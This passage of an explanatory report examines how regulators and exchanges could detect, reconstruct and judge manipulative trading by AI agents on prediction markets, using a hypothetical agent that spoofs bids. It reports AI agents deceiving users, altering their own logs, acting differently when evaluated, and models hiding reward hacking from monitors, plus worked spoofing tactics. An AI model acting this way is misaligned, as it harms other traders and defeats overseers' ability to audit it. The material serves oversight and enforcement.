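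The CFTC does not appear to have proposed a rule on trading agents by early December 2026. Giancarlo and colleagues report that Selig has said the agency will not make policy through enforcement cases. A provider that is unsure whether it must register therefore cannot count on a test case to settle the matter. It can ask staff for its own letter, register as a precaution, or operate on a lawyer's opinion and hope that a later rule is consistent with it.

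### Controls on an agent's trading

Most of the practical controls are simple, and the provider is often best placed to run them because it can stop an agent before an order leaves its servers and knows when the model or instructions change. The broker and exchange should still have their own controls because a faulty agent may not respond to the provider's, just as Knight Capital's servers kept sending orders after the original orders had been filled.

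A sensible default for a kill switch is to cancel waiting orders, block new ones and let a person decide what to do with the remaining positions. If the switch only blocks new orders, those already waiting on the exchange can still trade. If it sells everything, it may dump hundreds of contracts into a market with few buyers and turn a small loss into a large one. Somebody other than the agent must be able to press the switch at any hour, which for most retail users means that the provider needs staff on call.

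The table covers CFTC rules for event contracts. A registered firm that neglects a control the table lists as good practice might still have to defend that choice under Rule 166.3.

| Control | What it would do for Maria's account | Who is bound to run it | For whom it is good practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and exposure limits | Reject an order that is too large, or that puts too much of her money at risk in total | A clearing broker, for each customer account; the exchange must also screen every order but chooses the limits | Provider and introducing broker |
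| Price bands | Reject an offer to pay 90 cents for a contract that others are trading at 40 | Nobody by name; an exchange may use them to satisfy the risk principles | Exchange, broker and provider |
| Kill switch | Cancel the agent's waiting orders and block new ones | The exchange must be able to halt a market, but no rule requires a switch for each agent | Provider, broker and exchange |
| Testing | Run a new version with play money, including lost confirmations and false news | The exchange must test its own systems; nobody has an express duty to test a customer's agent | Provider, with a test system supplied by the exchange |
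| Approval of changes | Require a second person to approve a new model, tool or standing instruction, and keep the old version ready | Nobody by name for a customer's agent | Provider, with advance notice from the developer |

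## Detecting and reconstructing what an agent did

Limits and price bands can stop a single bad order from Maria's agent, but not a series of individually acceptable orders that together mislead other traders. The exchange's staff have to notice the series, freeze the account if necessary, rebuild the order history, identify the person behind the account and obtain the agent's own records. If the evidence is strong enough, they refer the case to the CFTC.

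Event-contract exchanges have little experience of this work. A DCM has its own duty to discipline traders, but JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* reports that none had done so over alleged manipulation of an event contract until 25 February 2026. Kalshi announced two insider-trading cases that day and did not mention an AI agent in its account of them.

### The alert

CFTC regulations require a DCM to have automated surveillance that loads each day's orders and trades within 24 hours of the end of the trading day. The software flags accounts that behave unusually, and a person decides whether to investigate. Exchanges rarely publish their thresholds for flagging accounts, since a manipulator could then trade just below them. The House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Kalshi in May for its criteria, thresholds and algorithmic tools.

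One common warning sign is a high cancellation rate. Suppose Maria's agent has bought 200 Yes contracts on New York's temperature at 40 cents, and the exchange then records these events:

| Time | Event in Maria's account |
|---|---|
| 11:02:10 | Offers to sell the 200 contracts at 45 cents |
| 11:02:14 | Bids 41 cents for another 900 |
| 11:02:31 | Sells the 200 to another trader at 45 cents |
| 11:02:32 | Cancels the bid for 900 |

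The agent makes $10 before fees. Its large bid made demand look strong and disappeared a second after the sale. If the account does this eleven times in a week and none of the large bids trades, the surveillance software should raise an alert.

Market makers also cancel most of their orders. A market maker offers to buy and to sell at the same time, perhaps at 40 and 44 cents, and earns the difference. When a new weather forecast makes both prices out of date, the market maker cancels the orders before a faster trader can trade against them. If it places 200 orders in a day and trades on six, it has cancelled 97% of them without misleading anyone.

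Staff therefore look at which orders the account cancels, and when. A market maker that has just sold would normally replace its bid at a new price, but Maria's agent cancelled its bid without replacing it. Staff can also compare how often large and small orders trade. Evidence at the trial of Michael Coscia, a futures trader convicted of spoofing in 2015, showed that about 36% of his small orders on CME traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones.

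Another warning sign is trading between linked accounts. If two accounts each make 10% of the purchases and 10% of the sales in a market, they should be on opposite sides of about 2% of trades by chance. If the figure is 40%, one person may be trading with themselves through both accounts. Wash traders also tend to deal mostly with other accounts that repeatedly open and close positions. But two market makers will often trade with each other in a quiet market, and two customers of the same provider may do so too if their agents react differently to the same news.

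Trades made shortly before news breaks can point to inside information. In October 2026, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary (Scripps News, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary*, 2026). An alert based only on bet size would have missed them. In one of its February cases, Kalshi flagged near-perfect success on unlikely outcomes, and customers who had noticed the trades in public data sent tips.

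Luck also produces some of these records. If prices are fair, the chance of winning five independent bets at 20 cents each is about 1 in 3,125, so among a million customers who each made five such bets, about 320 would win them all. An agent can also look like an insider because it reads a public announcement within a second and trades before most people have seen it. Staff need to compare the time of the order with the exact time of publication, and a news site's timestamp is not precise enough if it gives only the minute, such as "11:02".

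### Kalshi's and Polymarket's surveillance

In early 2026 Kalshi hired the surveillance company Solidus Labs to supplement its in-house systems across more than 4,000 markets. The exchange also set up an outside advisory committee and promised to publish statistics on flagged trades and investigations. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi and Polymarket added surveillance tools on 23 March, after two senators announced a bill to restrict prediction markets.

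Kalshi said in February that it had opened 200 investigations in the past year. In the first quarter of 2026, it opened more than 150 investigations into insider trading, blocked over 100 trades and referred at least 20 cases to law enforcement, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Reports 150+ Insider-Trading Investigations in Q1, Rolls Out Employer Checks*. Trading was also growing quickly, so the increase might reflect better detection, more misconduct or more customers. These figures cover insider trading, so they give little idea of how well Kalshi detects misleading orders like those in Maria's account.

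### Freezing the account

Kalshi froze both accounts in its February cases before the traders could withdraw any profits. A freeze on Maria's account should combine a kill switch for the agent with a block on withdrawals. The freeze can still be unfair to her if she is innocent, because a temperature contract may settle that evening while she is unable to sell. The exchange could instead block the agent and withdrawals but let Maria close her positions by hand.

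The agent may keep running on the provider's servers after the account is frozen, overwriting its old notes and perhaps trading through another account. Staff should therefore ask Maria, the broker and the provider on the same day to preserve their records. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, but the exchange cannot subpoena an independent provider, so it has to rely on a contract, Maria's cooperation or the CFTC.

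### The order history

The exchange must store every electronic order, change and cancellation, with enough timing detail to reconstruct the trading. Staff can therefore rebuild the list of bids and offers as it stood at 11:02:14. The exchange's records do not show what information the agent had at that moment, because it may have been working from prices it had received ten seconds earlier. That information is in the provider's logs.

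Outsiders will soon be able to check part of the trading history. Under the November 2026 data rule, exchanges must publish the time, contract, quantity and price of each trade as soon as practicable (Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent*). They must also report each contract's outcome, and the data source that decided it, to the CFTC by noon on the business day after the contract settles. The public data would include the sale of Maria's 200 contracts but not the cancelled bid for 900, because it never became a trade.

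### Linking the orders to a person

Exchange staff can use Maria's customer code to find her broker, and the broker's file to identify her. If the orders carry an operator identifier or a delegation record number, staff can also identify the provider. They should then speak to Maria by phone or video and ask whether she placed the orders herself, who held the API key and what she had told the agent to do.

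The CFTC does not always receive data that identifies a trader. Under the existing rule, quoted by DeFi Rate, an exchange must send such data only "if the [DCM] maintains such data". The new data rule closes that gap for event contracts, but exchanges have a year from publication to comply, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes event-contract reporting rule, ends no-action relief* (2026). The daily customer files should therefore begin around the end of November 2027. Until then, CFTC staff may have to ask an exchange for a trader's name before they can start.

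### The agent's own records

An investigation of a human trader relies on emails, chat messages and testimony. For Maria's agent, the nearest substitutes are the records in this table.

| Record | What it could show about the cancelled bids | Who is likely to have it | Does a CFTC rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's instructions | Whether she asked for this tactic | Maria and the provider | Probably, if the provider is a registered trading advisor |
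| Standing instructions | Whether the provider encouraged or prohibited the tactic | Provider | Not expressly |
| Model version | Which model investigators should test | Provider and developer | Not expressly |
| Tool calls, the agent's requests to other programs | The sequence of searches, price checks and orders | Provider | Only for the orders, which the broker and exchange must keep |
| Retrieved pages | Whether a new forecast explains a cancellation | Provider, if it saved copies | Not expressly |
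| Written reasoning | The reason the model gave before it acted | Provider or developer | Not expressly |
| Objective and reward settings | Which results the training encouraged | Developer, and the provider if it trained the model further | Not expressly |

The retrieved pages may be the most useful. If the agent downloaded a cooler forecast at 11:02:30, it had an ordinary reason to cancel a bid on hot weather. The record needs a copy of each page as well as its web address, because the page may have changed since. The reward settings matter most if the provider trained the agent itself. A reward is a score that a model is trained to increase, and a score based only on profit would favour any profitable tactic, including misleading bids.

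CFTC Regulation 1.31 generally requires registered firms to keep regulatory records for at least five years. A registered trading advisor must keep the documents that authorise it to trade for a client and a list of the trades. No CFTC rule mentions a model's reasoning or the pages it read. An unregistered provider can mostly choose what to keep, subject to its contracts and to any duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit.

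Logs may disappear before anyone asks for them. OpenAI's standard terms for business developers in 2025 allowed it to keep the text sent to and from its models for up to 30 days, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. CFTC regulations give an exchange up to 12 months to finish an ordinary investigation. Some developers also give their customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so those customers may never have had the full text.

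Two existing rules could apply to some of these records. Regulation 1.35 requires brokers and members of a DCM to keep records of their transactions, and the CEA's definition of a member includes anyone with trading privileges. Read literally, that could cover Maria if she traded directly on an exchange, though the CFTC almost certainly didn't write the rule for novices using phone apps. Regulation 38.254 requires exchanges to have rules that make traders keep records of their trading and produce them on request. An exchange could specify that these records include an agent's logs, which would give Maria a reason to choose a provider that keeps them.

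Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the logs. The provider may be a suspect, and an agent that can write to its own log files may be able to change them. The provider could make later changes detectable by sending the broker a digital fingerprint of each day's logs.

### Running the agent again

Giving a language-model agent the same information again may not reproduce its trades, because the model normally chooses each word partly at random. This method usually works for old bots that follow fixed rules.

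A model can still give different answers to the same question after its deliberate randomness is switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked one model the same question 1,000 times with that randomness off and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and then began to differ. This happened because a server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group slightly changes how the computer rounds its calculations. After the researchers rewrote the software that performs those calculations, all 1,000 answers matched.

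A rerun of a trading agent can diverge from the original at many points, because the agent makes hundreds of decisions, each affected by its earlier trades, its notes, current prices and whatever it finds on the web. The developer may also have withdrawn the model by the time the case begins. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the models it had publicly released, but a stored model is useful to an investigator only if the company agrees to run it or a court orders the company to do so.

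Repeated runs can still provide evidence if the provider saved the agent's inputs. Suppose investigators rerun the 11:02 decision 1,000 times, and the agent cancels the large bid in 870 of them. They remove the new forecast and rerun the decision another 1,000 times. If the agent cancels only 90 times, the forecast probably caused the cancellation. If it still cancels 860 times, the forecast was probably irrelevant, whatever the agent wrote about it.

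The model may recognise the exercise as a test and behave more cautiously for investigators than it did in the market. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people.

### Whether to believe the agent's reasons

Investigators could also ask the agent why it cancelled the bid. Its answer would be new text, written after the cancellation from whatever records it can still read. In a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, a safety research group, GPT-4 ran a simulated share portfolio and received an illegal tip about a merger. It often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

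Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence, but it can also leave out the real cause. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

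A model can also describe a method it did not use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first one's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the model not to write about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. The percentages come from 2025 models and will differ for whatever model Maria's provider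 uses.

An incriminating sentence in the agent's log, such as "place a large bid so that buyers pay more, then cancel it", is strong evidence when the orders match it. An innocent explanation deserves less weight, because a model can leave out its real reason. Investigators should check such an explanation against the pages the agent retrieved, the times of its orders and repeated runs of the agent. Even a reliable account of the agent's reasons would not settle whether the law treats those reasons as anyone's intent.

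### Referral to the CFTC

At the end of an investigation, the exchange's staff write a report with the facts, their analysis and a recommendation on whether to discipline the trader. Kalshi says it had to report both of its February cases to the CFTC. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* explains that the agency can bring its own case even after an exchange has imposed a penalty. The CFTC can also subpoena a provider or developer that the exchange cannot compel. In Maria's case, the referral to the CFTC should include the agent's logs or, if the provider refused to hand them over, a list of the logs that exist and when they will be deleted.

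The CFTC now has fewer people to handle such referrals. Its full-time staff fell 23%, from 708 at the end of the 2024 fiscal year to about 543 in April 2026, according to *CFTC Turns to AI as Staff Shrinks, Commodities Trading Evolves* (2026). NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026) found that the agency brought nearly 80% fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than its annual average over the previous decade. Former enforcement lawyers told NPR that departures had weakened the enforcement division and that its leaders had also ordered staff to close crypto cases, so the drop reflects policy as well as staffing.

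The CFTC told NPR that it was on track to hire about 100 people by the end of 2026. If nobody else left, that would bring its staff to roughly 640. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, planned to begin a review of the staff reductions in December.

Selig says AI is making up for some of the lost staff. In April he told Congress that the agency had authorised Microsoft's Copilot assistant for its employees and was building AI systems to flag fraud, manipulation and insider trading, crypto.news reported. By May he was describing tools already in use, and said feeding trading data into AI helped the agency decide where to investigate or "when we might need to send a subpoena to a trader", as quoted in Ars Technica's *The US is betting on AI to catch insider trading* (2026).

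Selig's statements do not include error rates, so it is hard to judge how well the tools work. The tools can search far more trades than a person could, but lawyers and investigators must still follow up every useful alert by sending a subpoena, questioning the user and reading the agent's logs. With a smaller staff, the CFTC depends more on the exchanges, which its enforcement director, David Miller, has called the first line of defence, according to Morrison Foerster (2026).

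### Trading on several exchanges

An agent can spread a scheme over several exchanges so that each sees only part of it. Suppose two exchanges list the same inflation contract, and an agent has bought Yes contracts on the larger one. It then spends $300 buying Yes on the smaller exchange, where few people trade, and raises the price there from 40 to 48 cents. Traders on the larger exchange notice and raise their bids, and the agent sells them its contracts. The larger exchange sees only an ordinary sale, because the purchases that raised the price took place on the smaller one, which sees only an eager buyer.

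Miller has suggested that exchanges sign information-sharing agreements. The new customer files should also help the CFTC, but they may be hard to match without dates of birth or taxpayer numbers, because two exchanges may record the same person's name or address differently. The task will also grow as more exchanges open. CoinLab reports that the CFTC was reviewing at least 12 applications from would-be exchanges in September.

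### Offshore and blockchain markets

Polymarket also runs a crypto-based platform outside the United States. The platform blocks American users, but some get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a computer's location. According to Ars Technica, the CFTC is looking for these traders. An agent on a rented foreign server can appear to be abroad without a VPN, even if its user is in Ohio.

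A blockchain gives investigators a permanent public record of completed trades, but it identifies traders by wallet address rather than name. Polymarket's crypto platform matches orders on its own computers and records only the resulting trades on the blockchain, so an investigator looking for misleading bids would need the company's private records of cancelled orders. If the company is abroad, the CFTC may have to ask a foreign regulator for help.

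Investigators can use one identified account to link others to the same person. In the insider-trading case against a Google engineer, the FBI allegedly linked several pseudonymous Polymarket accounts to him through one that he had opened with an Italian identity card, according to LexBlog. An agent can create a new wallet for every trade, but each wallet needs funding, and investigators can follow the transfers between wallets until they reach a company that checked its customer's identity.

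### A barred user with a new agent

In its February cases, Kalshi barred one trader for two years and the other for five. If an exchange barred Maria, she could try to return through a friend's account with a different agent. The new orders would carry a new key and perhaps come from a different model, so a search for the old agent's trading patterns might find nothing. The search could also flag innocent customers of her old provider.

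Links in the customer files are more dependable, and the agent's stored notes may also help. A user who wants to keep a profitable strategy may copy the old agent's notes into the new one, and an identical file would be hard to explain as coincidence.

A ban by one exchange does not automatically apply at another. The CFTC can order every registered exchange to refuse someone trading privileges, but only after bringing its own case. The exchange needs to know whether Maria or the provider caused the misleading bids before it decides whom to ban. If the provider's standing instructions produced them, banning Maria would leave the same agent trading for the provider's other customers.

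## Judging whether an agent's orders are manipulation under commodities law

An order history shows what Maria's agent did, but most of the CEA's prohibitions on manipulation also require scienter, a guilty state of mind. The required state of mind varies, so the same cancelled bid may violate one prohibition but not another. All of the prohibitions apply to a "person", so the CFTC must connect the orders to someone's intent or recklessness. A useful first step is to ask whether the orders would have been unlawful if Maria had placed them herself, because if they would have been lawful, no one is liable for manipulation.

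### The prohibitions and the intent they require

| Prohibition | Source | What must have happened | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price manipulation | CEA sections 6(c)(3) and 9(a)(2); CFTC Rule 180.2 | Someone with the ability to influence a price caused an artificial price | Specific intent to cause an artificial price |
| Attempted price manipulation | The same | Someone took a step towards causing an artificial price, even if the price never moved | The same specific intent |
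| Manipulative or deceptive device | Section 6(c)(1); Rule 180.1 | Someone used or attempted fraud or deception in connection with a swap, a future or a sale of a commodity | Intent or recklessness |
| Spoofing | Section 4c(a)(5)(C) | Someone placed a bid or offer | Intent, when placing it, to cancel it before execution |
| Disorderly trading at the close | Section 4c(a)(5)(B) | Someone's orders or trades showed disregard for orderly trading while the settlement price was being set | Intent or recklessness |
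| Wash trading | Section 4c(a)(1) and (2) | Someone bought and sold the same contract at the same or a similar price | Intent to avoid a genuine market transaction |
| Violating bids or offers | Section 4c(a)(5)(A) | Someone bought above the lowest available offer or sold below the highest available bid | None |

Specific intent means that the person aimed at the result. Recklessness is a lower standard. The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), its guidance on the three prohibitions in section 4c(a)(5), defines recklessness as behaviour so careless that it is hard to believe the person did not realise what they were doing. Accidents and ordinary negligence do not qualify.

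The last prohibition in the table rarely matters for AI agents on an electronic exchange, even though it requires no bad intent. The matching system automatically gives a buyer the lowest available offer, and the CFTC does not apply the prohibition where a trader cannot choose a worse price.

In a civil case, the CFTC must show that a violation more likely than not occurred. The Justice Department can prosecute price manipulation and knowing violations of the spoofing ban as crimes, with up to ten years in prison, but it must prove them beyond a reasonable doubt.

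These provisions cover both swaps and futures. Most event contracts are structured as swaps, though an exchange can also list them as futures (North, Morris and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)*). The spoofing ban doesn't depend on that classification, because it covers any conduct on a registered exchange. Even if the Supreme Court decided that football contracts were not swaps, the words of the ban would still cover orders for them on a designated contract market (DCM).

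### Bids for 40,000 contracts

Suppose Maria has put $20,000 into her account and nobody has set a limit on her agent's orders. The agent buys 5,000 Yes contracts on New York reaching 90°F at 40 cents each, for $2,000. It then bids 42 cents each for another 40,000. Other traders, some using software that reads the list of waiting orders, take this as a sign that somebody expects a hot day and raise their own bids to 46 cents. Half a minute after placing the large bid, the agent sells its 5,000 contracts at 46 cents, and a second later it cancels the bid.

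The agent has made $300 before fees (5,000 × $0.06). When the price falls back to 40 cents, the people who bought from it are down by the same amount.

If the exchange reserves collateral for waiting orders, the bid ties up 40,000 × $0.42 = $16,800. The agent gets the money back when it cancels, so repeating the tactic costs almost nothing, but the requirement limits the size of the bid. A trader with $2,000 in cash could bid for fewer than 5,000 contracts at that price. An exchange that checked for collateral only when an order traded would let someone with an almost empty account display the same 40,000-contract bid.

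Limits in the agent's own software would also help. Prediction Arena allowed no more than 15% of an account to go into one market, and the same rule would have capped Maria's agent at $3,000 in this contract.

The large bid carries some risk. If the true chance is 40% and other traders fill the whole bid, the agent will have bought 40,000 contracts for two cents more than each is worth, an expected loss of $800. It could also lose the full $16,800 if the day is cool. But once other people are bidding 46 cents, anyone who wants to sell will trade with them first, so the agent's bid is unlikely to be filled.

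### Whether the bid was meant to trade

If Maria had placed these orders by hand, the CFTC would probably look at spoofing first. Two of the four examples of spoofing in its 2013 guidance fit the facts well: placing or cancelling multiple orders to create a false appearance of market depth, and doing so to push prices artificially up or down. A single order is enough if the trader had the prohibited intent. The CFTC does not require proof that the trader meant to manipulate the market, but it does require more than recklessness, and it exempts cancellations that are part of a good-faith attempt to trade.

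Spoofing requires that the trader already intend to cancel the order when placing it. If Maria sincerely bid 42 cents and then withdrew the bid because a cooler forecast arrived, she would not have spoofed. This timing matters for an AI agent that makes a new plan every few seconds. It might place the bid intending to buy, sell its old contracts when the price unexpectedly rises, and only then decide to cancel the bid and hold cash. A human who did that would have a good defence. The defence would fail if the agent had written "bid, sell, cancel" in its plan before placing the first order, although someone would still have to decide whose plan it was.

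The agent's probability estimate is useful evidence of whether its bid made sense. If the agent put the chance at 44% throughout, it could expect to gain two cents on each contract it bought at 42 cents or sold at 46, so both orders were reasonable. Market makers routinely trade this way. But the agent could still expect a profit from buying at 42 after the sale, which makes the cancellation hard to explain. If the estimate was 38%, each contract bought at 42 cents would lose an average of four cents, so an agent trying to make money had no reason to want the bid filled.

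If the provider has saved the agent's inputs, investigators can also rerun the half-minute of trading with different events. In one version, nobody raises their bids and other traders start selling to the agent at 42 cents. An agent bidding in order to buy would usually leave its bid in place. If it almost always withdraws the bid as soon as the first few contracts trade, it behaves like the program in the leading criminal case on spoofing.

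### The decoy program in *United States v. Coscia*

In 2011 Michael Coscia, the futures trader whose small orders were filled far more often than his large ones, commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the opinion of the federal appeals court in Chicago, describes one round of the programs' trading in copper futures.

Coscia's program first offered five contracts for sale at slightly more than the market price. It then placed large buy orders at three rising prices, each closer to that offer, and the five contracts sold. Next it did the reverse to buy them back at a lower price, bidding for five contracts while offering 184 at falling prices. Once the small bid had traded, it cancelled the large offers. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over about ten weeks, Coscia's programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and made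 him $1.4 million.

Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park said the programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, when the small order had completely filled, or when someone began to fill a large one. The last condition is the most damaging to Coscia, because someone who wants to buy does not normally withdraw when they find a seller.

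Coscia argued that his orders were real and that anyone could have traded against them, as some people did. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders, who use computers to trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98% of their orders. When CFTC lawyers asked why only the large orders were programmed to avoid being filled, he answered that this was how the program worked and he had not given it much thought.

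A jury convicted Coscia on all counts after a seven-day trial in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The appeals court upheld the convictions and the sentence in 2017. It reasoned that lawful traders cancel an order because of something that happens after they place it, whereas Coscia intended from the start to cancel every large order. A stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level, is lawful because the trader wants it to trade if the price reaches that level.

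Some of the evidence against Coscia has a close equivalent in Maria's account, and some has none.

| Evidence | Coscia | Maria's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Request to whoever built the software | A decoy to pump the market | An instruction to make money |
| Reason for cancelling | Three conditions that Coscia had approved in the code | A fresh decision by the model |
| Orders filled | On one exchange, about 52% of small orders and 0.5% of large ones | The whole small order and none of the large one |
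| Time on the market | 0.57% of large orders lasted more than a second, against 65% for other high-frequency traders | About half a minute |
| Average order compared with average trade | About 16 times as large; other traders' ratios ranged from 0.9 to 2.6 | 4.5 times as large, counting the sale and the large bid |

The trading statistics would count against a person in Maria's position, though half a minute is far less suspicious than a few milliseconds, and a single episode proves much less than ten weeks of them. The main difference is in the first two rows, because Park's testimony and the cancellation conditions tied the program's behaviour to what Coscia wanted. Without such evidence, prosecutors could show that Maria's agent regularly cancelled large bids, but not that Maria knew about it.

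Judge Ripple's opinion also upheld Coscia's conviction under a separate federal fraud statute, which covers commodities for future delivery. A defendant could argue that the statute doesn't cover event contracts that are swaps. Prosecutors would then probably turn to the general wire fraud statute, which isn't limited to particular financial products.

### Igor Oystacher's mouse

The CFTC has also brought spoofing cases without a programmer's testimony. Igor Oystacher, who owned a trading firm in Chicago, made his own decisions and entered his own orders. St. Eve (2016), in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*, describes a mouse that placed large orders with the left button and small ones with the right. Another tool slightly randomised their size.

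According to the CFTC, Oystacher put large orders on one side of the market and waited for other traders to join them. He then used a software function called "avoid orders that cross", which stops traders from trading with themselves by cancelling any existing order of theirs that would match their new one. If he had bids waiting at one price, he would place an order to sell at that price. The function cancelled his bids, and his new order traded with the traders who had joined them. This happened within five milliseconds, too quickly for those traders to react. The CFTC's complaint listed more than 5,200 such orders in five markets between 2011 and 2014.

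Citadel Securities, one of the largest traders of US stock-index futures, found the pattern before it knew who was behind it. After noticing its profits falling, the firm built a program called the "Pull-Swipe Detector" to flag moments when more than half the quantity displayed on one side of the market disappeared just before a trade of at least 200 contracts on the other. Richard May, who ran the Citadel team, told the court that the trading had cost the firm millions of dollars. Event-contract exchanges could use a similar test to find agents like Maria's, with a threshold suited to much cheaper contracts.

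In July 2016, after an eight-day hearing, Judge St. Eve refused the CFTC's request for an injunction but imposed some restrictions on Oystacher and his firm. She then rejected their argument that the spoofing ban was too vague to apply to them. Clifford Chance's *US court determines that circumstantial evidence can prove manual spoofing* (2016) concludes from that ruling that the CFTC can prove intent from a trader's pattern of orders, the market conditions and examples of individual trades.

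Oystacher and his firm settled in December 2016 for $2.5 million. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Chicago Trader Igor B. Oystacher and 3Red Trading LLC* (2016) reports that the court found he had entered orders he never intended to fill. Both sides had agreed to the court's order, so no trial tested that finding.

A more recent case suggests that a spoofing claim based on statistics alone can be weak. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* reports that the CFTC dropped a case it had filed in 2023 and cannot bring the same claims again. The defendants had argued in September 2025 that the firm's documents did not support the accusation and that the CFTC was relying mainly on an economist who had never traded commodity futures. They also argued that their orders were normal in fast-moving energy markets. The dismissal does not mean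 that a court accepted those arguments, but a lawyer for someone in Maria's position would repeat them.

The pattern of orders could show what Oystacher intended because nobody disputed that he chose them. Maria did not place her orders herself, so the same pattern would at most show how her agent makes decisions. Cline (2026), a lawyer at an AI company who wrote to the CFTC about event contracts, calls this problem the "intent gap".

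### Deception and recklessness

The CFTC can avoid part of the problem by using Rule 180.1, which covers reckless conduct as well as intentional conduct. The rule prohibits schemes to defraud, misleading statements about important facts, and other deceptive practices. The CFTC does not have to show that the deception produced an artificial price. It charged Oystacher under both this rule and the spoofing ban for the same trading.

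If Maria had bid for 40,000 contracts by hand to fool other traders, she would almost certainly have broken the rule. It is harder to judge someone who did not plan the deception but ignored clear signs of it. Suppose the provider's staff receive eleven alerts in a week, each showing a large bid that disappeared just after a sale. They read the alerts, see that the agent is profiting from these bids, and leave it running. Leaving it running looks much more like recklessness than failing to foresee the first episode does.

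A bid for 40,000 contracts gives a false impression of demand only if the bidder does not intend to buy. The provider therefore has a serious argument that, if nobody had any intention either way, there may have been no deception for it to be reckless about. In United States v. Coscia, Judge Ripple accepted that real orders can create an illusion of market movement, but still found the deceit in Coscia's intention to cancel them.

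The CFTC could answer that the provider knew the agent regularly placed large bids and withdrew them before they could trade. Other people reasonably took those bids as offers to buy. On this view, the provider would be reckless about a misleading practice, even though no person intended to cancel any particular order. This seems the better reading of a rule that expressly covers recklessness, but it would go further than existing spoofing cases, in which the defendant chose the orders or designed the program that placed them.

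The argument works only if the fraud rule covers conduct that the narrower spoofing ban does not. A defendant would object that Congress required intent for spoofing and that the CFTC should not avoid that requirement by calling the same conduct fraud. The CFTC could reply that Congress wrote two separate prohibitions, and that a practice can violate one without violating the other.

### The four-part test for price manipulation

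Section 6(c)(3) prohibits manipulating the price of a swap, future or commodity, and CFTC Rule 180.2 repeats the prohibition. Section 9(a)(2) makes it a crime. None of them defines manipulation. The CFTC and the courts use a four-part test, which the agency set out in cases such as *In re Cox* (1987):

1. The accused had the ability to influence market prices.
2. The accused specifically intended to create a price that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand.
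3. An artificial price existed.
4. The accused caused it.

The first part is easy to show in Maria's case, because the price rose from 40 to 46 cents after the bid appeared. Causation is also plausible if no new forecast came out during that half-minute. The other two parts are much harder to show. Intent is difficult for the same reason as before, but here recklessness is not enough, and the intent must concern the price, not just the cancellation of an order.

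The CFTC can avoid proving an artificial price by charging attempted manipulation, which requires only the intent and some act towards carrying it out. This would help if other traders had ignored the bid and the price had stayed at 40 cents. But the case would then depend even more on intent, the element that an AI agent makes hardest to prove.

### Why the CFTC lost to DRW

*CFTC v. Wilson* shows that the test can be difficult to apply even to a person who openly wanted to move a price. Donald Wilson and his firm, DRW, had bought a new type of interest-rate future. They thought other traders had underpriced it by overlooking how its daily payments to holders raised its value. When nobody traded near the end of the day, the exchange calculated the settlement price partly from the bids displayed at that time. DRW placed bids during that period, the settlement price rose, and DRW received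 larger payments on the contracts it already owned.

The CFTC charged Wilson and DRW with manipulation and attempted manipulation in November 2013. Judge Richard Sullivan heard the case without a jury and ruled against the agency in December 2018. Aitan Goelman, who was the CFTC's director of enforcement when the case went to trial, stresses in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove* that Wilson admitted trying to influence the price and had succeeded. Goelman was not a neutral observer, but his description of the ruling is fair.

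Sullivan found that DRW honestly wanted to trade at the prices it bid and believed that the resulting settlement prices reflected supply and demand. FinanceFeeds' *CFTC not to appeal NY Court ruling in market manipulation case* quotes his view that understanding a product better than its inventors is not improper. Sullivan also rejected the CFTC's argument that a price is artificial simply because someone intended to influence it, since that would let proof of intent also prove artificiality, a separate part of the test.

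The ruling would protect an agent that bid 42 cents because it estimated the chance at 45%, even if it expected the bid to push up the value of contracts it already held. It would protect an agent much less if the agent planned to withdraw the bid, because Judge Sullivan relied on DRW's willingness to trade. As a trial judge's decision, the ruling does not bind other courts, and Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018) describes it as unclear how the reasoning would apply to the newer provision on deceptive devices, which does not require an artificial price.

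### An artificial price for an uncertain event

For a wheat future, the CFTC can compare a suspicious price with what buyers are paying for actual wheat, or with futures for other months. For a contract on whether New York will reach 90°F, the price would have to be compared with the true probability, which nobody can observe. The outcome doesn't show whether the price was right either. Even if New York reaches 90°F, a price of 46 cents may have been too high, because the true probability may have been only 40%.

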